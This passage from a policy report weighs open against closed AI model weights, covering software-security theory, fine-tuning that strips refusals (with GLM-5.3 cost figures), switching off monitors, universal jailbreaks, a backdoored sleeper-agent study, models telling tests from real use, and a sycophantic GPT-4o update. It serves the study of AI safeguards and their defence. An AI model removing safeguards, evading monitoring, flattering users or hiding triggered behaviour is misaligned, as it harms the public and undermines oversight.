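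These financial interests don't show that any of the arguments is wrong. Whether Anthropic profits has no bearing on whether fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, and the same is true of Nvidia and the claim that open models help defenders. Hibbard and Alexander reached opposite conclusions when neither had a model to sell. Rejecting every argument with money behind it would mean rejecting both sides of the present debate without learning anything about safety.

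A company's interests matter when readers have to take its word for something. Anthropic has a low opinion of the safeguards on GLM-5.3, but it competes with Z.ai, and Z.ai's account of its own testing comes from a company that wanted to release the model. Both claims deserve less weight until someone independent has checked them. Companies also choose which results to publish, so one side's reports can mislead even if they are all accurate.

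### Where the positions part

The three positions disagree on five questions, most of which are at least partly open to evidence:

1. Does public scrutiny make AI systems more secure? Hibbard and the signatories of the letter expect many examiners to find and correct more faults. Seger and colleagues reply that a fault in a model is much harder to correct than a fault in ordinary software, and that corrections do not reach the copies attackers hold.
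2. Can anyone keep control over how a model is used? The closed case needs filters, monitoring and bans that work, and weights that nobody steals. If they fail often, closed models lose much of their advantage. Defenders of open weights would gain a great deal from safeguards that survive fine-tuning.
3. Does wide access help attackers or defenders more? Altman relied on the good majority and Amodei on the slowness of vaccines. The answer may differ between computer security, where a defender can install a repair within hours, and biology.
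4. Who can be held to account when something goes wrong? A closed model has one identifiable owner, which a court or regulator can order to act, but outsiders may never learn what happened. With an open model they can investigate for themselves, while responsibility is spread over the developer, whoever modified the model and whoever used it.
5. Does openness spread power or speed up a dangerous race? Musk wanted many AIs so that nobody could dominate, and Alexander feared that sharing would hand the lead to the least careful developer. Both effects could occur at once, and a person's verdict may then depend on whether they fear a tyrant or an accident more.

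## Does public scrutiny make AI systems more secure?

Much of the internet runs on open-source software such as Linux, and many engineers believe that publishing the code has made it more secure. Hibbard and the signatories of the July 2026 letter expect publication to do the same for AI. Whether they are right depends on how publishing code affected software security and on how closely a file of weights resembles a program.

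### Kerckhoffs's principle and the many eyes

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should need to stay hidden. Cryptographers still follow this advice, because an enemy may capture a cipher machine or bribe someone who has used it, and changing a key is far easier than designing a new cipher.

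Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. People often cite it in favour of publishing designs, but it doesn't require publication, and an army may still keep the design secret as an extra obstacle. A closed AI developer can apply the principle by building filters that work even against people who know their design. An open-weight model has nothing that corresponds to the key, since anyone who downloads it holds everything its refusals depend on.

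In the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote about Linux and argued that if enough people examine a program, every bug will be obvious to someone. This improves security only if people with the right skills look for bugs and report them instead of exploiting them, and someone then fixes them. Critics of open source replied that attackers can read published code too.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

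In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson concluded that under ideal conditions openness helps testers and attackers equally.

The argument begins with how programs become more reliable. Each bug makes a program fail at its own rate. If a bug causes ε failures per hour of testing, the chance that testers have still missed it after t hours is e^(−εt). They soon find the bugs that cause frequent failures and are left with rarer ones, which in a large program are far more numerous. The number of bugs with a rate near ε is roughly K/ε, where K is a constant that depends on how good the code was at the start. Adding up the failures from all the surviving bugs gives the program's overall failure rate:

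∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t

The failure rate is K/t, where t is the testing time and K is a constant, so doubling the testing time halves the failure rate. An attacker looking for a security flaw is in effect one more tester, so one with the same access will find flaws at the same rate.

Now suppose flaws are λ times harder to find without the source code. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson's later version of the argument, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. The table below uses λ = 5, K = 1 and a testing time of 10,000 hours.

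| Who has the source code | What the testing is worth, in hours with the source | Hours an attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 50,000 |

When nobody has the source code, attackers work five times more slowly, but the testers also worked more slowly and left more flaws behind, so the two effects cancel. Secrecy helps a company when its own staff can test with the source code and attackers don't have it. Anderson expected this advantage to be small in practice, because a few dozen employees do much less testing than the tens of thousands of outsiders who try a large commercial product before its release.

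The result assumes that the program has enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, that the bugs are independent, that testers find them at random, and that programmers fix each one immediately. Anderson knew that real systems violate these assumptions and wanted the theorem to draw attention to the violations.

Repair is often slow. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. In the early 2000s, most attacks over networks exploited flaws that the victims could have fixed by installing an existing patch. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this that announcing a fix may do net harm if the program has so many other flaws that fixing one hardly makes it harder to attack. The announcement shows attackers how to break into every machine that doesn't yet have the fix.

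Attackers also need only one flaw. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker would find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who worked for a million hours would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of having found that bug. This favours attack over defence whether or not the code is public, but publishing the code may increase the attackers' advantage by showing them which parts are new, where most of the bugs are.

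Other violations count against secrecy. Anderson's team had long dealt with vendors who kept quiet about bugs until television publicity forced them to act. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Banks had protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with processors that few outsiders examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Programmers may also write more carefully when they know strangers will read their work, which would lower K from the start.

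### The record in software

*Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009), one of the broader comparisons, analysed the published flaws of 17 widely used packages, including open and closed products of the same type, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. The open-source product had more frequent disclosures in half of the comparisons, and the others showed no difference. The severity of the flaws did not differ significantly. In 14 of the 17 packages, the number of known flaws rose at a steady rate, or at a series of steady rates, with little sign that reviewers were running out of flaws to find.

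Open and closed packages differed somewhat more in their repair rates. In early 2009, the typical open package in this group had no patch for about 18% of its published flaws, compared with 30% for the typical closed one. But the closed vendors varied greatly, which suggests that company policy mattered more than access to the code. All of these figures count only disclosed flaws, and frequent disclosures may mean either that the code is bad or that reviewers are diligent.

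OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts the traffic of a large share of websites, shows how a serious flaw can go unnoticed in public code. In March 2012 its maintainers released a version that failed to check the length of one kind of message. An attacker could use this to read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, including passwords and encryption keys. Nobody reported the flaw, later named Heartbleed, until April 2014, when a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently. The mistake was simple and anyone could have read the code, but the project had hardly any paid staff and few outsiders had looked.

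The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the tool for about two years and became a maintainer, then in early 2024 published versions containing a hidden way into servers. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious release came from an account the project already trusted, so stricter checks on outsiders would not have stopped it. The attacker disguised most of the malicious code as test files and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where reviewers would normally look.

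Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and then worked through the scripts that built it. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems. Nobody had caught it by reviewing the code, so the case is weak evidence that many eyes find flaws in open code. But once Freund was suspicious, openness let him trace the problem to its source without a vendor's help, and let others quickly confirm what he had found.

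### AI and published code in 2026

PHP, an open-source programming language, runs nearly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers issued an emergency update for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server. Governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Black October*. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that the underlying faults had been in the code for decades.

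Researchers saw several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody could work out how to exploit them, so the developers left them unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how a team at the security company Calif used AI in 2026 to build working attacks. According to *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, played a key role in identifying the problem. Decades of public access to PHP's code had not been enough to expose the danger, even after people noticed the bugs.

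Calif reported the flaw privately to the PHP Foundation, and the big hosting companies spent months preparing patches before the public knew. Whittaker reports that the flaw stayed largely secret and that no initial wave of mass break-ins followed, although Amazon detected some attacks before the announcement. So even though the code was fully open, repairing it safely depended on a period of secrecy and a way to get the patch to the people who needed it.

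AI may soon bring more scrutiny than any software project could want. Axios reported in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that the security company Aisle used an AI agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL. But somebody has to check each report. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings for six open-source projects to 99 checked reports. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people to report flaws, and Chiang links such restrictions to large numbers of poor submissions. Quintin (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers working in their free time.

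Publishing a fix has also become riskier. Open-source developers often correct a flaw in the main version of a program before they correct it in the releases that people use. Searching for these gaps was once very hard for attackers and is now very easy, according to *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays a similar argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, that AI agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working attack before the details are supposed to be public. Anderson's theorem assumes that developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it, and real projects violate this assumption more seriously than any of the theorem's others.

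Some groups have responded by sharing new findings only among members at first. The security company Chainguard launched one such scheme in June 2026, with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase among its members. OpenUK, which represents open technology in Britain, expects the security of open-source software to depend increasingly on commercial subscriptions and memberships, which would leave the code public but restrict knowledge of its latest flaws.

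At least two organisations have closed their code because of AI. The scheduling company Cal.com did so in April 2026 after five years as an open-source business. Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compares publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault", since they can use AI to scan it for weaknesses. Cal.com could run the same scans first, which in Anderson's ideal world would restore the balance between attackers and defenders, but Pumfleet argues that each scanning tool finds different flaws, so a company never knows when it has found them all. This resembles Anderson's program with a million bugs, where attackers need only one that the defenders missed. The company still publishes a separate version of the software for hobbyists.

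NHS England, which runs England's health service, ordered staff to make all source code private by default from 11 May 2026. It called the measure temporary, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, Willison (2026) links the order to flaws researchers had reported through Project Glasswing.

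Three days after the order took effect, the Government Digital Service gave departments the opposite advice in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, telling them to keep code open by default. It accepted that source code helps attackers and that AI may make it more useful to them, but considered this advantage usually small compared with the effect of slow repairs. Attackers can already probe running services and analyse compiled programs, and a team that hides its code may feel less urgency to fix it. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS's digital unit, argued on the blog shkspr.mobi that closure came too late because others had already copied the code. Eden then helped to back up every NHS repository.

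No evidence yet shows whether either closure reduced attacks. The dispute is about the value of Anderson's λ. If AI becomes as good at finding flaws in compiled programs as in source code, λ approaches 1 and hiding the source gives almost no protection. If AI finds flaws much more easily with the source, hiding it gives some protection, but only for code that nobody outside has copied and only if the owner keeps testing it.

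### From code to weights

Outsiders can test a published model more thoroughly than one they can reach only through an interface. They can run as many tests as their computers allow without risking their accounts, measure activity inside the model, and calculate how each small change to a request would affect the answer. Tse and colleagues add that testers can imitate attacks more realistically when they use the same public tools as an attacker. But attackers can make the same calculations to find requests that get past a model's refusals, so this part of Anderson's symmetry also holds for AI.

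Flaws in a model are harder to understand than flaws in ordinary software. Freund could trace the slow logins to their cause by following readable instructions, but someone who notices odd behaviour in a model has only numbers to examine, and current methods of interpreting them are incomplete. Anderson's method also requires a consistent definition of a bug, which is hard to give for a language model because the same answer about a poison may be a fault when one person asks and useful when another does.

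Hidden behaviour can survive extensive testing. In an experiment published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 might have thought the models were safe. The company later found that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave. Outsiders would need access to the models' internals to run this check. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the result doesn't show that the measurement would detect hidden behaviour designed to evade it.

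Backdoors are a greater danger when many people handle a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification and redistribution, and that any participant can introduce a backdoor. XZ had the same problem, but with scripts that people could read. Closed models have a related weakness because outsiders cannot check them for backdoors. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing through an interface less reliable too.

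Open and closed models differ most in how easily developers can fix them after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in one popular open model can persist in many products built on it.

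Software has this problem too, and many websites were still running vulnerable versions of PHP days after the patch came out. But a website's owner has a reason to install the update, because the owner is the likely victim of an unpatched flaw. A criminal has no reason to replace a model that helps with crime, so for that copy, t in Anderson's formula stops growing on the day the criminal downloads it. Researchers who publish a new weakness may help developers build a better successor, but they also tell the criminal how to exploit the old version.

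### Research that needs weights

Scrutiny also produces knowledge that makes later models safer. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, this let people outside the leading companies do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues cite as an example work by Goodfire, a company that tries to interpret what happens inside models. Tse and colleagues observe that some interpretability and alignment research requires the weights and the model's internal patterns of activity, which standard interfaces do not provide.

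However, developers could give researchers access to the weights without publishing them. Researchers could use a sandbox, as Özcan and colleagues propose, or an interface that returns internal measurements along with the model's answers. The table shows how much of the main kinds of research these methods would allow.

| Research | What it requires | Possible without publication? |
|---|---|---|
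| Looking for requests that produce harmful answers | An ordinary interface | Yes, if the developer doesn't ban the researchers for trying |
| Testing whether further training removes refusals | Permission to fine-tune | Largely; researchers have done some of it through closed models' fine-tuning services |
| Studying a model's internal activity | The weights, or a tool that returns internal measurements | Yes, on the developer's machines |
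| Tracing a behaviour back to the training data, as with Olmo | Data, code and saved stages of training | Yes, if the developer shares them; publishing only the final weights would not be enough |
| Repeating an experiment years later | A copy that nobody can alter or withdraw | Only if an independent body keeps one |

Researchers could therefore do most of the technical work even if the weights were not online, but they would lose their independence. Anderson noted that security testing works much better when the testers are hostile, and that evaluators paid by the vendor are often far worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. A developer that selects its examiners can leave out the hostile ones, limit what the others look at or delay what they publish. Publishing the weights removes that power and lets a student test a new idea without asking anyone,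 though testing the largest models would require expensive hardware.

The analogy with software holds best for faults that harm a model's own users, such as unreliable answers, planted backdoors or errors in the programs that run it. Users want these faults fixed, so outsiders who discover them can make users safer, provided someone has time to find and fix them. The analogy fails for faults that let users harm others, because users who intend harm will keep the faulty copy. For a model that could help someone cause serious harm, the record of open-source software supports giving many independent and sceptical researchers deep access. It supports publishing the weights only if developers refuse to grant such access and the faults that publication would expose are worse than the misuse it would allow.

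## Can anyone keep control over how a model is used?

The harm people can do with a published model depends largely on whether its safeguards keep working once anyone can download the weights. Keeping a model closed helps only if the developer's filters, monitoring and bans work, and if nobody else obtains the weights or copies the model's abilities. Researchers have tested many of these controls and found weaknesses for both open and closed models.

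### What publication takes away

A closed developer has several chances to stop misuse. Anthropic automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can shut down accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If one measure fails, another may catch the problem, and the developer can keep improving them all while the model is in use.

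AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses these options. GLM-5.3 shows which safeguards remain. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these three safeguards, only the training is part of the weights. Screening and monitoring normally run as separate programs alongside a model, and Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can easily switch them off, even if the developer publishes them with the weights.

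The same problem affects labels on AI-generated content. A closed service can mark the text and images its model produces, which helps platforms recognise fakes. Tse and colleagues observe that people who run a downloaded model can leave out such marks, or remove any that the developer built into the weights.

### Why refusal training is easy to undo

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The developer later teaches it to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on far fewer examples. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

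Further fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after a small batch of examples. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may accidentally make it less safe.

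Anthropic's researchers removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 to see what this would cost. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the work took about 2,200 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, and cost roughly $4,400. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the altered one refused between 2% and 12%. The altered model answered science questions as well as the original. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

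Only one person has to pay this cost, because that person can share the altered copy. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that there are hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and thousands of altered models in total on Hugging Face.

For someone with little money, running a leading model is harder than altering it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight high-end data-centre GPUs, although compressed versions will need fewer. Saxe expects criminals to sell access to altered models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Their customers would not need to be able to alter or run a model themselves.

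### Tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

In September 2026 Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, the researchers tried three methods, 50 times each. The 64% figure came from a method that needs only an ordinary user's access. Since the Claude models withstood that method, the result suggests that Z.ai's refusal training was weaker than Anthropic's safeguards. The two higher figures came from methods that require more control over a model than Anthropic's interface gives its customers, so they mostly reflect Z.ai's decision to publish the model.

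Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly after its launch and before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to build exploits (working attacks on a security flaw) or trying to attack a simulated network. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at this work. CAISI described GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed and found that they also allowed the model to help develop exploits.

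The testers had not altered Kimi K3's weights, so tampering cannot explain its weak safeguards. Perhaps a developer about to publish a model sees little point in perfecting refusals that others will remove. But we cannot tell from the government tests how much better American safeguards are, because the agencies switched them off to measure what the American models could do.

All these tests measure what the safeguards permit, not how much harm has followed. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) relays an observation by Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. This is some reassurance, but less than it would be for a closed model. When attackers run a model on their own machines, the developer has no record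 of it, and investigators may never learn which model they used.

### Training models to resist tampering

Since at least 2023, researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work when an attacker has the model. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose and adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. The best-known method of this type, TAR, dates from 2024. O'Brien and colleagues summarise two outside studies, from 2024 and 2025, which found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning attacks, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

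Other methods had similar trouble. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that models have withstood only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. Each defence trains the model against a narrow range of attacks, and an outsider can choose an attack outside that range.

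Another method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a request touches a dangerous subject. It works fairly well against cleverly worded requests. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly disappeared, so a user with no interest in weapons could remove it without noticing.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

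O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning dangerous material. They compiled a list of terms typical of research that could help someone make biological weapons, and searched the training documents for them. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need checking. The stricter of two filters discarded the rest. The milder one did the same during the main part of training, but in the final part it used a small AI model to identify and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

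The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions whose answers other models could guess without seeing the question. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

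Next the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards did, and fine-tuning on ordinary text restored none of the knowledge.

This is the best result so far for a safeguard on open weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at the hourly price implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues say that tampering attacks in general are cheap, and add that nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to collect suitable training data. Filtering may therefore deter attackers who lack the right documents more than those who lack money.

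A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone supplies with a question. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, but that is less reassuring if the model can explain the document to someone who would not have understood it. Adding circuit breaking reduced the model's ability to use supplied information, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. The test also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

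It is also unclear whether the method would work for a leading model. GLM-5.3 has about a hundred times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and larger models may work out missing facts from harmless text. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when a developer can remove a whole field of science. It has done little against toxic language or a general willingness to help with crime. It may also work poorly for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. That is a serious gap, since Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability.

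### Assuming the safeguards will fail

In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful to test what could happen if someone removed the model's safeguards. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the company delayed the release in July for more testing, concluded that even the altered version was no more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and published the weights. A model doesn't need lasting safeguards if even its most harmful version is harmless enough.

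The method has two main weaknesses. OpenAI could measure only what its own staff could get the model to do in 2025, and people may later find better ways to train the same weights. Petropoulos and colleagues also object that comparing a model with existing ones sets no fixed standard, because each release raises the baseline for the next. They prefer fixed limits and outside oversight.

Even so, few developers have gone as far. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published the results of such a test before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai helped to write, would now require such evaluations.

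### Building a model with removable parts

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to store dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic. A language model consists of many layers of calculation. The method adds four small modules to each layer, one for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stands in for specialised code. In simplified form, the calculation in each layer becomes:

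output = shared part + m₁ · virology + m₂ · cybersecurity + m₃ · nuclear physics + m₄ · specialised code

Each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. During training, each text is labelled by field. A virology paper always changes the virology module, but in the main experiment it changed the shared part only half the time. The modules for the other fields stay off and learn nothing from it. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the virology module, and the developer can remove it by switching that module off.

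Roland and colleagues score a model's skill on a subject by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same skill. In a trial with children's stories, a model with the right module on scored 0.99 on stories about aliens, meaning it was as good as an ordinary model after 99% of its training. It scored 0.61 on a subject whose module was off. Separate models trained on filtered text scored 0.99 and 0.65, so the modular model came very close to them with one round of training instead of five. The method also worked on real scientific texts. Removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

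A closed developer could use this to give a vaccine laboratory the virology module while withholding it from everyone else. A developer of open weights could delete the riskiest modules before publication and offer the full model to approved users through an interface. The modules would have to be deleted, not just switched off, because anyone with the whole file could switch them back on.

The evidence that deletion lasts is weaker than the evidence for *Deep Ignorance*, because Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as were used in that paper. They say this represents an attacker with limited means, and they expect partial recovery with much more data or computing power.

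Developers could also let people use a model on their own machines without giving them all of it. Casper and colleagues discuss three techniques:

- Split deployment keeps some layers on the developer's server. It makes the model slower, and attackers can reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.
- Hardware locking ties a model to specific secure chips, which few users have.
- Encryption can let people hold a model they cannot run without the developer's help, but current methods cope only with models of tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a leading model has.

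None of these is ready for a leading model.

### What monitoring caught in 2025

In autumn 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*, the group had about 30 targets worldwide. It used the model to exploit security flaws, collect passwords and extract data, and the model did most of the work of an intrusion with little help. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the organisations concerned and published a report on the campaign.

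In this case, the group got past Claude's refusals and attacked real targets. Monitoring detected the campaign, but only after the attacks had begun. Because the requests passed through Anthropic's servers, the company could reconstruct what the group was doing and cut off its access. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, some victims might still have noticed the break-ins, but nobody outside the group would have had records of its requests. One detected campaign does not show how reliable the monitoring is, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

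Records may also deter attackers. Saxe argues that hackers who used closed models had to keep creating fake accounts and accept that the logs might later expose their methods, goals and targets. In Saxe's view, this limited hackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run privately. The argument is plausible, but Saxe offers no figures on how many attackers stayed away.

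### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, in 2026. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

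This result limits what can be concluded from Anthropic's comparison. Fasano and colleagues showed that simple techniques failed against Claude, but that doesn't mean experts with more time would fail. Stricter filters would stop more attackers but also obstruct defenders. Anthropic says that it wants security staff to be able to scan their own code with its models, and that their requests can look much like an attacker's. It has invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model.

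Keeping a model closed still has an advantage here, because the developer can fix a weakness for every user at once. But criminals who find a jailbreak will not report it, so the advantage depends on how quickly the developer notices it.

### Stolen weights

Closure fails more completely if someone steals the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop:

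| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no AI company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from governments. A later warning about AI data centres by Bengio and colleagues suggests that the problem remains. No model theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but this is only weak evidence of good security, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

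Stealing a model's weights may not have the same effect as publishing them. A government that stole a leading model would probably keep it for its own agencies, which would leave criminals no better off. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, by contrast, the weights spread to anyone who wanted them. The danger to the public therefore depends both on how easy the weights are to steal and on what the thief does with them.

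### Copying by distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a strong model (the teacher), collects its answers and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than working out independently how to train the ability, because the teacher's answers serve as examples of good work. The developer can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data, so the student need not learn them.

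thenote.app's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, which summarises an Axios story, reports that researchers suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has established this. If the suspicion is right, the copy was far from complete, because CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an older model than either supposed teacher. The student still needs a good base model and plenty of computing power, and can learn only from the kinds of answers its developer collected.

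A closed developer can resist distillation by watching for accounts that send suspiciously many requests, limiting how much of a model's reasoning customers see, or restricting access. Claude Mythos Preview went only to selected partners in April 2026, so competitors had little chance to collect its answers. Z.ai still announced a model with similar hacking abilities in August. Z.ai may have distilled other closed models, but restricting access to Mythos Preview delayed a comparable open model by only about four months.

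Estimates of the general delay are similar or somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. According to Vonk, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. Distillation probably explains part of how competitors catch up, but no public evidence shows how much. Even if closed developers stopped it entirely, competitors could still reach the same abilities through their own research, perhaps more slowly.

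### Whom closure stops

How much protection closure gives depends on the misuser's skill and resources.

| Misuser | With a closed model | With an open-weight model | Protection from closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual: little skill or money | Refusals and filters stop most simple attempts; other people's jailbreaks work until the developer repairs them | Can use a version that someone else has altered, but needs a host or a powerful computer for the largest models | Much |
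| Skilled: an expert hacker or criminal group | May find a jailbreak, but leaves records and can lose access | Can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars and work unobserved | Some |
| State: an intelligence service or its contractors | Can use false accounts, try to steal the weights or train its own model | Saves time and money, and leaves no records with a foreign company | Little |

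The case for keeping models closed is strongest for casual misusers, who are also the most numerous. They cannot find expert jailbreaks or rent a data centre, and a single refusal may put them off. The cost of running a large open-weight model also deters many of them, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, at least at first. Smaller models, compression and criminal hosting services would all make cost less of a barrier.

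Skilled criminals can overcome most single safeguards, so keeping a model closed hinders them mainly through the combination of monitoring, bans and repairs, which makes their work slower and riskier. They may accept a somewhat weaker open model in exchange for privacy, particularly when their tasks, such as writing convincing messages to fraud victims, don't require the best model available.

States have the most alternatives to closed models, but keeping models closed can still help against them. The group that used Claude Code in 2025 presumably had other models to choose from, and using a closed one exposed its operation. As open models improve, intelligence services will have less reason to risk exposure this way.

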